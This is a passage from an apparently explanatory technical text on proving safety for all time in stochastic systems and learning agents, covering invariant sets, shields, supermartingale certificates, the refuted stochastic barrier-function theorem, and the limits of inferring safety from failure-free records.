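The standard result about such chances is the *Borel–Cantelli lemma*, which has two parts. If the sum of the pₜ is finite, then with probability one only finitely many unsafe steps occur, whether or not the steps are independent. If the sum is infinite and the unsafe steps are independent, then with probability one infinitely many occur.

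Infinite-horizon safety allows no failures, so having only finitely many is not enough. For example, if a robot falls exactly once, on a random day, its failure chances pₜ add up to 1, but its chance of never failing is zero. If failures at different steps are independent, the chance of failing at a step doesn't depend on past failures, so pₜ equals rₜ. The chance of never failing is then positive exactly when every pₜ is below 1 and the pₜ have a finite sum.

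Without independence, an infinite sum also doesn't settle whether the chance of never failing is above zero. In the fleet where one robot in a hundred has a fault that keeps it at the bottom of the stairs, pₜ is 0.01 at every step and the sum is infinite, yet 99% of the robots never fall. The per-step risks are 0.01 at the first step and zero from then on, which correctly gives a 99% chance of never falling.

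The requirement that every rₜ be below 1 also matters. For the robot that falls exactly once in every hundred steps, at an unpredictable moment, the risk of a first fall, given no fall so far, is 1/100 at the first step, 1/99 at the second, and so on up to 1 at the hundredth. These risks add up to only about 5.2, but the last factor in the product is zero, so the chance of never falling is zero.

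The risk rₜ can decline even when no individual robot is getting safer. Suppose each robot in a fleet has its own constant slip rate, and the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The robots with high rates fall early, so the risk among the survivors declines; after n crossings, the risk at the next one is 1/(n + 2). The sum of these risks is infinite, so each robot is certain to fall eventually. If instead half the robots have a slip rate of 1% and the other half have a rate of 0, the risk among the survivors declines fast enough to have a finite sum, and half the fleet never falls.

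### A region needs a part without risk

Wu and colleagues prove a result about where a positive chance of never failing can come from. In their model, the next state is f(x, d), where x is the current state and d is a random disturbance drawn independently at each step from the same distribution. Any policy is fixed and forms part of f. Besides the assumptions described earlier, the result requires that the safe region be bounded and that the set of possible disturbances be bounded and include its boundary.

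A *robust invariant set* is a set S of states such that f(x, d) lies in S for every x in S and every possible d. By the theorem, the safe region contains a non-empty robust invariant set if and only if at least one starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever.

A system that starts in such a set never leaves it, which proves one direction. Conversely, if some state has even a 1% chance of staying safe forever, then some state is safe under the worst possible sequence of disturbances. The highest chance of survival in the region is therefore either 0 or 1, although individual states can have chances in between.

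One of the paper's test systems is simple enough to work out by hand. The safe region is a disc of radius 1, and at each step the distance r from the centre becomes

r × | 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d |

where d lies between −1 and 1. The worst case is d = 1, which multiplies r by 0.9 + r². This factor is at most 1 when r² ≤ 0.1, so the inner disc with a radius of about 0.32 is a robust invariant set. It covers a tenth of the area.

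From r = 0.5, four disturbances close to the maximum push the system out of the safe region, so its survival chance is below 1. The chance is still above zero because, when disturbances are small, the distance roughly halves at each step and the system soon enters the inner disc. In the paper's main version of the example, large disturbances are extremely rare. Even from the outer edge, the system leaves at the next step only if d exceeds 0.357, about five standard deviations from the mean. The survival chance is therefore close to 1 almost everywhere, although worst-case disturbances can push the system out from nine tenths of the region.

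The proof starts from the survival chance V(x), the chance of staying safe forever from state x. This equals the average of V over the possible next states, with unsafe states counted as zero. The continuity assumption and the bounded region ensure that V attains its highest value, m, at some state. Suppose m is above zero, and take a state where V equals m. The average over its next states is m and none of them has a value above m, so the next state must have value m with probability one. That state is safe, because unsafe states count as zero. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system almost surely stays safe forever, and m must be 1.

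The last step is to show that the system stays in the set of best states under every possible disturbance, not just almost surely. If some possible disturbance took the system out of the set, then by the continuity and support assumptions it would leave with positive probability, which contradicts the previous step.

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, had already proved the part about probability one. They call a set *absorbing* if the system, starting anywhere in the set, stays in it with probability one. For continuous dynamics and a bounded region that includes its boundary, they show that the survival chance is zero from every starting state exactly when the region contains no non-empty absorbing set. Their theorem also covers unbounded disturbances. Wu and colleagues added the step from staying in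 the set with probability one to staying in it under every disturbance. This lets a designer look for the safe set without knowing how likely each disturbance is, and their method for certifying safety from data relies on it.

Tkachev and Abate also show how quickly survival becomes unlikely. If the region has no absorbing set, then for some number of steps m and some ρ below 1, the chance of surviving m steps is at most ρ from every starting state. The chance of surviving km steps is then at most ρᵏ, so it can't decline as slowly as it does under a risk of 0.01/t.

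The theorem can fail if the region is unbounded. Suppose a climber on an endless ladder falls from rung t with probability 0.01/t² and otherwise moves up to rung t + 1. From the bottom rung, the chance of never falling is 98%, but every rung carries some risk, so the ladder contains no absorbing set. The same ladder fits in a bounded region if rung t is placed at height 1 − 1/t. If the region includes its boundary, it also contains height 1. The risk tends to zero as the climber approaches that height, so by continuity, a climber at height 1 stays there without risk. That single point is therefore an absorbing set, consistent with the theorem.

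A learning agent can resemble the climber. Its memory affects its later actions, so that memory is part of the whole system's state, and it can grow without limit. The agent's risk of failing may keep falling even while it moves among the same few rooms.

### Noise without an upper limit

Suppose a car must stay within one metre of the centre of its lane, and random gusts push it sideways by distances that follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which has no upper limit. Even if the steering returns the car to the centre before every gust, some gusts will push it too far. With a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, about one gust in 1.7 million moves the car more than a metre. At ten gusts a second, the car will more likely than not exceed the one-metre limit within 34 hours.

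If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, reaching the same point takes about ten thousand times the age of the universe. The chance of *never* leaving is zero in both cases, because the risk at each step stays constant and positive.

Laurenti and Lahijanian also give added Gaussian noise as an example in which the probability of staying safe over an infinite horizon is zero. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) states as a general rule that infinite-horizon safety requires disturbances with bounded support. For systems with Gaussian noise, *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) instead limits the chance of leaving the safe region within K steps.

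The rule has exceptions if the noise vanishes somewhere. Tkachev and Abate study a system on a line whose next state is x(μ + σξ), where μ and σ are constants and ξ is Gaussian. There is no noise at x = 0, so that point is an absorbing set. For other starting states, the outcome depends on the average of log|μ + σξ|. If this average is negative, the state tends to shrink, and a system that starts close enough to zero has a positive chance of staying between −1 and 1 forever. If it is zero or positive, the system is certain to leave that interval from every starting state except zero. The theorem guarantees that some starting state has a positive chance of survival, and in this case zero is the only one. When μ = 0, this happens once σ reaches about 1.89.

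An upper limit on the noise is not enough for safety either if the steering is too weak to counter it. Suppose a gust moves the car by at most 30 centimetres, but the steering can correct only 20 centimetres per step. From anywhere in the lane, 21 consecutive gusts in the same direction, each close to the maximum, push the car out however it steers. If gusts are independent and such strong ones are possible, this sequence will occur eventually. Steering that can correct 30 centimetres per step keeps the car in its lane forever. How often strong gusts occur affects how long the weaker steering lasts, but not whether it eventually fails.

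### Finding the safe states in a finite MDP

In a finite MDP, a simple elimination finds the states from which an agent can be almost surely safe. We start with all the safe states, remove any state where every action has some chance of leading outside the remaining set, and repeat until there are no more states to remove.

For the delivery robot, the starting set contains the depot, the landing and the back corridor. The landing drops out because its only action can lead to a fall. The depot stays because the robot can wait there or take the long way, and the corridor stays because it leads only to itself or the depot. Nothing drops out in the next round, so the depot and the corridor form the robust invariant set.

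The elimination uses only the support of the dynamics, meaning which transitions are possible, so the landing would stay in the set only if the slip rate were exactly zero. The support also determines whether a state has *any* chance of endless survival, since the agent needs only a possible path through safe states to the invariant set. The size of this chance depends on the probabilities. For example, a robot that starts on the landing can cross once and use the corridor from then on, which gives it a 99.9% chance of never falling.

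If the elimination removes every state, every policy has zero chance of surviving forever. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability, and suppose the elimination takes k rounds. In a state that drops out in a given round, every action has a chance of at least p of leading to an unsafe state or to one that dropped out earlier. Any policy therefore fails within k steps with probability at least pᵏ, whatever the agent has learned so far. The chance of surviving n blocks of k steps is at most (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. So even an agent with unlimited memory needs somewhere it could stay without risk. The robot that crosses the landing with probability 1/t² can keep reducing its risk only because it can stay in the corridor instead.

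*Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) uses the invariant set as a core and adds states around it. If some action leads from a state directly into the core with probability at least ε, the agent can stay safe forever from that state with at least that probability. At ε = 0.999, this adds the landing to the robot's depot and corridor.

The elimination always ends when there are finitely many states, but it may go on forever when the state is continuous. The 2021 survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* lists computing absorbing sets for continuous systems as an open problem. In practice, a designer can often use an invariant set that isn't the largest one.

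Almost-sure safety depends on which transitions are possible, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the answer. Tkachev and Abate show this with a system that has an absorbing set in its safe region. They add a probability δ, at every step, of jumping to a random state that may be unsafe. If δ is small, the two models make nearly identical predictions for the next step, but any δ above zero lowers the best chance of surviving forever from 1 to 0. If δ is one in a billion and every such jump is unsafe, a system that starts in the original absorbing set still has a 99.9% chance of surviving a million steps.

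## How is safety for all time proved when the dynamics are known?

If the designer knows the dynamics, checking a single step from every state can prove safety for an endless run. For almost-sure safety, the designer looks for a set of states that the agent can always stay in. For a positive δ, the designer looks for a danger score, assigned to each state, that doesn't rise on average.

### Shields without a horizon

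The shields described earlier look a fixed number of steps ahead. A shield needs no horizon if its designer has computed the largest set of states in which the agent can stay forever. It blocks every action that has any chance of leading out of that set. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018 (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

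Suppose a robot drives on a slope divided into nine squares. A pool begins just below row 3, and walls close off the other three sides.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | dry | ice | ice |
| Row 2 | dry | dry | ice |
| Row 3 | dry | ice | ice |

The robot can drive up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it drives into a wall. On a dry square it always goes where it steers. On ice, one time in ten, it slides one square downhill instead.

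The elimination described earlier then goes as follows:

1. On B3 and C3, any action can end with a slide into the pool, so both squares drop out.
2. On C2, any action can end with a slide to C3, so C2 drops out.
3. On C1, any action can end with a slide to C2, so C1 drops out.
4. On B1, the robot can slide only to B2, which is dry. Nothing else drops out.

Column A and squares B1 and B2 remain. The shield blocks driving right from B1, and driving right or down from B2 and A3. Every other action from these five squares keeps the robot in this set, and each square has at least one such action. A robot that starts in the set therefore never reaches the pool, even if a learning algorithm chooses at random among the permitted actions. The shield blocks no more than it must, because each blocked action has some chance of leading to a square from which no policy is almost surely safe.

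This can mean giving up a lot to avoid a small risk. A robot on C1 that immediately drives left, and keeps heading for safe ground if it slides, ends up in the pool only about once in 900 attempts. If the parcels are on C1, a robot with this shield will never collect one.

### Certificates and Ville's inequality

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose average next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. A gambler's money is a supermartingale if the bets are fair or unfavourable. To use this idea for safety, we fix a policy and look for a function V of the state with four properties:

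1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most δ at the starting state.
3. V is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
4. From every safe state, the average of V over the possible next states is at most its present value.

Such a function is called a *supermartingale certificate* or a *stochastic barrier function*. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) uses the same conditions with V divided by δ, so the scaled function starts at no more than 1 and must reach 1/δ before the system becomes unsafe.

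*Ville's inequality* turns these conditions into a bound on the chance of ever failing. If M is a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at M₀, then for any λ > 0

P( M ever reaches λ or more ) ≤ M₀ / λ

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) states it for M₀ = 1 and λ = 1/δ, so the right-hand side is δ.

To prove the bound, suppose many gamblers each start with M₀ and stop playing as soon as they have at least λ. Since no bet is favourable, their average holding after n rounds is at most M₀. Those who have stopped hold at least λ each, and the others hold at least zero. The average is therefore at least λ times the fraction who have stopped, so that fraction is at most M₀/λ. The bound doesn't depend on n, so it still holds as n grows without limit.

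To apply it, let M be the value of V along the run, frozen at the first unsafe step. M starts at no more than δ and reaches at least 1 if the run ever becomes unsafe, so the chance of the run ever becoming unsafe is at most δ.

The true chance of ever failing, as a function of the state, satisfies the conditions because it is 1 at unsafe states and, at safe states, equals its expected value at the next state. Ville's inequality shows that no certificate can be smaller than this chance. A certificate is therefore an upper bound on the chance of failure that a designer can check one step at a time.

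### A reserve that grows on average

Suppose an agent has a reserve of money in whole units. At each step it gains one unit with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4, and it is ruined if the reserve reaches zero. Take V(x) = (2/3)ˣ. The average value after one step is

0.6 × (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)ˣ

V is therefore constant on average. It is never negative and equals 1 at zero, so all the conditions hold. Starting from 10 units, the chance of ever being ruined is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. It is about 0.03% starting from 20 units and below one in a million starting from 35. These bounds are the exact chances of ruin, because if an agent escapes ruin, its reserve grows without limit and V shrinks to zero.

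Like the climber on the endless ladder, the agent always faces some risk but tends to move to levels where the risk is smaller.

Now suppose the reserve can't exceed 20 units, and the agent forfeits any gain beyond that. From any level, 20 losses in a row lead to ruin, and the probability of such a streak is 0.4²⁰, about one in 90 million. An endless run has endlessly many chances for this streak, so ruin is certain. Starting from 10 units, it takes about 49,000 steps on average. With a cap of 100 units, ruin is still certain but takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps on average.

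The certificate fails only at 20 units, where the agent stays with probability 0.6 and drops to 19 with probability 0.4, so the average of (2/3)ˣ rises by a fifth. No other function can replace it, because a certificate can't be smaller than the true chance of ruin, which is now 1 everywhere. Similarly, for the bounded regions that Wu and colleagues study, a certificate with a bound below 1 can exist only if the region contains a robust invariant set.

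### Bounds that grow with time

A designer can relax the fourth condition and let V rise by up to c per step on average. This is the *c-martingale* condition. For a run of H steps, the quantity V(sₜ) + c(H − t) is then a supermartingale, because the second term falls by c at each step. Ville's inequality gives

P( unsafe within H steps ) ≤ V(s₀) + cH

Laurenti and Lahijanian give this bound in equivalent form. For the capped reserve, c is a fifth of (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.00006. Starting from 10 units, the bound on the chance of ruin is 7.7% for 1,000 steps and 62% for 10,000 steps, while the true chances are about 3.5% and 20%. Beyond 16,338 steps the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, so an infinite-horizon guarantee needs c = 0.

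The relaxed condition is popular because designers can use it with Gaussian noise, where a nonzero chance of staying safe forever is often unattainable. The bound can be loose even over short runs. In an example from Laurenti and Lahijanian, a system moves along a line in independent Gaussian steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts within 0.25 of the centre and must stay within 1 of it for ten steps. Its true chance of doing so is about 99%, but a polynomial certificate of degree four guarantees only 82.75%. The simplest choice of V, which is 1 outside the safe region and 0 inside, guarantees nothing. A step from the edge leads outside with probability one half, so c must be 0.5, and the bound on the chance of leaving reaches 1 after two steps.

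*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) confirms that a single fixed certificate gives low safety bounds over longer horizons, especially for systems that are unstable or have many variables. Certificates that change from step to step gave higher bounds on all the paper's test systems. The toolbox *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026) computes certificates orders of magnitude faster than earlier programs, with tighter bounds.

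### Shields with a risk budget

A certificate checks a policy after it has been chosen. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the same mathematics to build a shield that, while the agent is still learning its policy, keeps the chance of ever failing at or below p.

The first step is to compute the smallest achievable chance of ever failing from each state. For the icy slope, these minimal risks are:

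| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11% |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Row 3 | 0 | 10% | 11% |

On C3, for example, the best action is to drive up. The robot slides into the pool with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches C2. From C2 it should drive left, which returns it to C3 with probability 0.1. The risk r at C3 therefore satisfies r = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × r, which gives r of about 0.11.

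The shield then gives the agent a *safety level*, the chance of failure it is still allowed. The level starts at p. With every action, the agent also chooses a new level for each possible next state. The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level, and no state may receive a level below its minimal risk.

Suppose the robot starts on B1 with a level of 1%, and parcels keep appearing on C1. If it drives right, it reaches C1 with probability 0.9 and slides to B2 with probability 0.1. It may choose a level of 1.1% for C1 and 0.1% for B2, because 0.9 × 1.1% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 1%. On C1 it can stay by driving up against the wall. C2 requires a level of about 1.099%, so the robot can keep its 1.1% whether it stays or slides there. It can therefore collect parcels until its first slide. On C2, with a level of 1.1%, it can only drive left.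 If that succeeds, it reaches B2 with a level of at most about 0.001%, too low for another visit to C1.

The level never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale. It must be 1 at any unsafe state, because the minimal risk there is 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p. This holds for any policy the agent follows within the shield, including during training. With p = 0, the method gives almost the same shield as the method of Alshiekh and colleagues.

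The level is a memory of the risk the agent has already taken. The agent may need this memory to get the best reward, because the reward is discounted and the risk isn't. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in the shielded problem is also the best among all policies that meet the limit, provided the minimal risks are exact. The agent loses a little reward if these risks are slightly too high, but the safety guarantee fails if they are too low. Value iteration, the usual algorithm, starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping it early gives risks that are too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that also computes upper bounds.

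They tested the shield on six tasks with 81 to more than 100,000 states and limits of 0.1% to 5% on the chance of failure. The shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout training. Two standard methods that constrain expected cost seemed to learn the constraint too, but neither obtained good rewards on every task. The shielded agents usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones, and much more slowly when they had to find a bridge or a way around a field of lava that blocked the direct route.

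The designer must know the part of the dynamics that matters for safety but can leave out the rest. In the largest task, a version of Pac-Man, the shield tracks the agent and the ghost but not the coins.

### The theorem that failed

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) appeared to show that a simple condition keeps a system safe for all time with probability one, even under Gaussian noise. The paper studied systems that move in continuous time while noise constantly disturbs them. It modeled the noise as *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path whose change over a period of length t has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t.

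Let h(x) be a function that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Clark called h a *zero-control barrier function* if the controller can always ensure that

average rate of change of h ≥ −h

Without noise, this condition is enough to keep the system safe forever, because h can shrink no faster than e⁻ᵗ and so never reaches zero. Clark's theorem stated that the condition also keeps a noisy system safe forever with probability one.

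*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem with a one-line counterexample. Clark himself is a coauthor. The system is pure Brownian motion with no control, the safe region is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −x everywhere in the region, so the condition holds. But a path that starts at 1 reaches the edge by time 1 with probability 32%, and by time 100 with probability 92%. Given unlimited time, it is certain to leave the region, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero, whereas the theorem gave a probability of one.

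The mistake is in an induction. Clark's proof picks a level θ between zero and the starting value of h, and divides time into stretches at the moments when h crosses θ. It then compares h with a simpler process U. If U is no higher than h at the start of a stretch, it is no higher at the end, where the next stretch begins. The proof concludes that U never exceeds h, and then shows that U is unlikely to fall far.

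This argument covers all of time only if the stretches add up to an infinite length, and for Brownian motion they don't. Once the path reaches θ, it crosses θ infinitely often within any length of time, however short. The first crossing and all later ones therefore happen at the same instant, and the stretches between them have length zero. The induction goes through infinitely many stretches without getting past that instant.

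So and colleagues prove this from the symmetry of Brownian motion. At any moment after the path reaches θ, it is equally likely to be above or below θ, so the probability that it has crossed within any short period τ is at least one half. Since τ can be as small as we like, the probability of an immediate crossing is also at least one half. Blumenthal's zero–one law restricts the probability of such an immediate event to 0 or 1, so here it must be 1.

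Nishimura and Hoshino had already noticed in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (2022) that the theorem contradicted another published result. They gave an example in which the condition holds but the system can leave the safe region. At least five other papers had relied on the guarantee, according to So and colleagues.

### What remains of the guarantee

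Clark's paper also contains a theorem about *reciprocal* barrier functions, such as 1/h, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe region. The condition limits how fast such a function may rise on average. The original proof uses the same induction, and So and colleagues could neither complete it nor find a counterexample. They instead proved the theorem with a tool that measures how much time a path spends near a level, rather than counting its crossings. They show that, for any finite period, the barrier function stays below some finite value with probability as close to one as desired, so the system almost surely doesn't reach the edge in that period. Since this holds for periods of every length, the system almost surely never reaches the edge.

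Written in terms of h, the condition is the original inequality with an added correction term, the variance of the noise in h divided by h. Unless the noise vanishes at the edge, the controller's push away from the edge must grow without limit as the system approaches it.

The push must also grow fast enough as the distance h to the edge shrinks. For noise of unit strength, a push of 1/(2h) is enough to prevent the system from reaching the edge. A push of 1/√h also grows without limit, but it leaves a positive chance of reaching the edge. At a distance of 0.01, these pushes are 50 and 10. A push of 0.4/h has the same form as 1/(2h) but is too weak, so the system can still reach the edge.

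This result is consistent with the earlier finding that a car under Gaussian gusts eventually leaves its lane. The car corrects its course only between gusts, and a single gust can carry it over the line. In continuous time the path can't jump, so a push that keeps growing as the system nears the edge can always act before the system gets there. A real motor has a maximum force and a real controller acts at intervals, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. When the required probability is one, Mallik and Žikelić recommend proving sure safety instead, using an ordinary barrier function that holds under every possible disturbance.

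### Learned certificates

We could guess the certificate for the growing reserve, but finding one is the main difficulty for a robot arm or a car. Older methods search among polynomials and generally need polynomial dynamics. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained neural networks as certificates.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, train a policy and a certificate V together. A *learner* adjusts both networks until the conditions seem to hold, and a *verifier* then checks them on a grid of states. To cover the states between grid points, the verifier requires V to fall by an extra margin at each point. The margin depends on the grid spacing and on how steeply the functions involved can change. A network that passes this check is a proven certificate, however it was trained. If the verifier finds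 a violation, the learner trains again with that state as an example.

Their certificates apply to *reach-avoid* tasks, in which the system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. For these tasks, V must fall by at least a fixed amount on average until the system arrives. The system may take unlimited time to reach the target, but the guarantee ends there. For an agent that acts forever, the designer has to leave the target set empty, which reduces the conditions to the four above.

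Within three hours of computing time per task, the method certified a success probability of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. It also repaired some poor policies. The verifier could not certify a briefly trained policy for the two-dimensional system, but it certified 96.7% after four rounds of further training. The same procedure failed for the pendulum.

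Probabilities much closer to one are hard to certify this way. If the tolerated chance of failure is one in a million, V must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least 1,000,000 at the unsafe states. Such a steep function requires a very fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. This change and better estimates of the network's steepness made it possible to verify reach-avoid probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

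Two papers from 2026 extend what certificates can cover. Mallik and Žikelić allow the dynamics to contain parameters, such as a failure rate, for which the designer knows only a range. They treat each parameter as an extra part of the state that never changes, so one certificate covers the whole range. Their tests use random walks, and in one worked example the certified probability of safety is only 10%. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) start from the value function, the estimate of future reward that many reinforcement learning algorithms already compute. They prove that, with a suitable reward, a simple transformation turns the value function into a certificate for almost-sure properties of endless runs. So far they have tested this on small grid worlds.

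For the largest systems, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a different kind of certificate, which guarantees safety under every possible disturbance, without probabilities. The systems must be *monotone*, meaning that raising any part of the state or the disturbance never lowers any part of the next state. Road traffic is monotone if adding cars to one road never reduces the number of cars on any road at the next step. The paper also assumes that if some level of congestion is unsafe, every heavier level is too.

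Under these assumptions the worst state in any box of states is its upper corner, so the verifier can check a limited number of corners instead of a dense grid. With a suitable division into boxes, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, where competing methods ran out of memory or found no certificate. The method needs an accurate simulator and prior knowledge that the system is monotone, but not the system's equations.

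### Checking a certificate after deployment

A certificate is valid only for the model it is based on. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the deployed system and raising an alarm if the certificate's value increases more than the model allows.

In their example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01. According to the model, it slips backwards by the same distance a quarter of the time, so its distance to the target falls on average. The model omits a steep section where slips are more common. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on a slip before every step. With a stake of 0.2, for instance, its wealth grows by 15% after a slip and shrinks by 5% otherwise. If the model is right, the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The monitor can therefore raise the alarm at 100 and run forever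 with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the robot in fact slips half the time, the alarm typically comes after about a hundred steps.

The same test works for safety certificates. But the monitor checks only the steps the system takes, so it can't detect model errors in states the system has not yet reached.

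## Why can finite data not establish safety for all time by itself?

Any finite record of safe steps is compatible with a small, constant risk of failure at every later step, and over an endless run such a risk makes failure certain. Therefore, data can establish safety for all time only together with an assumption about how the system works. This is true both for an observer of a fixed system and for a learner that has to choose a policy.

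### Inference from a clean record

Suppose an inspector watches a robot take n steps without a fall, knows nothing else about it, and assumes that its risk of falling, r, is the same at every step. The probability of n steps without a fall is then (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is larger than about 3/n, this probability is below 5%, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. The inspector can therefore state with 95% confidence that r is at most about 3/n. This upper bound is 0.3% after 1,000 steps without a fall and 0.0003% after a million.

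*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites such a calculation for self-driving cars. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a type of self-driving car has a death rate no higher than this, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death.

After n steps without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk per step is about 3/n. This bound never reaches zero, so it never rules out a constant positive risk, which would make failure certain in an endless run. Even if the risk fell with the bound, to 3/t after t steps without a failure, the sum of the risks would be infinite and the chance of never failing would still be zero. The bound gives little assurance even for the next n steps, because a robot whose risk equals the bound has only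 a 5% chance of surviving them, the same chance it had of surviving the first n.

Bayesian inference gives a probability instead of a bound. The inspector starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of r, and uses the record to update it to a *posterior*. A uniform prior treats all values of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It leads to

P( next m steps are safe ) = ∫(1 − r)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dr / ∫(1 − r)ⁿ dr = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

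After 1,000 clean steps, this probability of staying safe is 99.9% for the next step, 50% for the next 1,000 steps, 9% for the next 10,000 and 0.1% for the next million. It tends to zero as the number of future steps grows.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) find the same pattern for programs that run in continuous time. If an observer with no prior knowledge has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. A common requirement for critical aircraft equipment is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. For an even chance of another 10⁹ hours without failure, the observer would need to have already watched the program run for 10⁹ hours without failure, which would take about 114,000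 years on a single computer.

Stronger prior beliefs improve the prediction, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand hours. The observer can conclude that the system meets the target only by more or less believing so before the test. A good record with earlier products adds little. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the observer began with a uniform prior over its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is about 92%, well short of the near-certainty that such systems require.

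Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. In such tests, doubts about the test equipment become the main limit on confidence. The two also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

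All these calculations assume a constant risk. Without some assumption that connects future steps to past ones, a clean record implies nothing about even the next step. A robot with a part that always breaks at step n + 1 produces the same n clean steps as a robot that never breaks.

### Belief that the risk is exactly zero

The uniform prior rules out an endless safe run because it gives zero probability to r = 0. Under any prior, the chance of surviving m more steps is the posterior average of (1 − r)ᵐ. As m grows, (1 − r)ᵐ shrinks to zero for every r above zero but stays at 1 for r = 0. The chance of never failing therefore equals the posterior probability that r is exactly zero.

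Suppose the inspector starts with a 10% belief that r = 0 and spreads the other 90% uniformly between 0 and 1. Then

P( r = 0, given n clean steps ) = 0.1 / ( 0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1) )

After 1,000 clean steps, this probability is 99.1%. Under the purely uniform prior, the probability of an endless safe run was zero after the same record, so the difference comes entirely from the 10%.

The result also depends on where the inspector puts the other 90% of belief. If all of it is on a risk of one in a thousand per step, the record raises the belief in zero risk only to 23%. If all of it is on a risk of one in a million, a thousand clean steps are almost as likely as they would be with zero risk, so the belief stays at about 10%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, conclusions are very sensitive to the choice of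 prior. Assessors who choose a complete prior without evidence for it risk dangerously unsound reasoning.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this choice. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can justify, then calculates the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs allows. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, treat the case where the only such belief is a probability P that the risk is exactly zero. They prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single risk q. The chance of m more safe steps after n clean ones is then

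[ P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ ] / [ P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ ]

If q is large, the clean record practically rules it out, and if q is tiny, a failure in the next m steps is unlikely. The worst value lies in between. After 1,000 clean steps, the formula guarantees the following chances of further safe operation:

| Prior belief in zero risk | Next 1,000 steps | Next 10,000 | Next million | Endless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
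| 10% | 48% | 16% | 10.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50.2% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90.1% | 90% |

As the horizon grows, the guarantee falls to the prior belief that the risk is zero. A longer record would improve the guarantees for finite horizons but not the one for all time, because the remaining risk may always be too small for the record to have revealed it. An inspector who commits to one prior with some belief in zero risk will become convinced that the risk is zero as clean steps accumulate, but the number of steps this takes depends on the rest of the prior.

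Software can have zero risk of dangerous failure, because a program without dangerous faults cannot cause one. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this to explain how certifying aircraft software could work. Checks during development can support a belief that the program has no such faults, although they don't measure a failure rate. The chance of surviving any number of flights is then at least as high as the probability that the program has no such faults.

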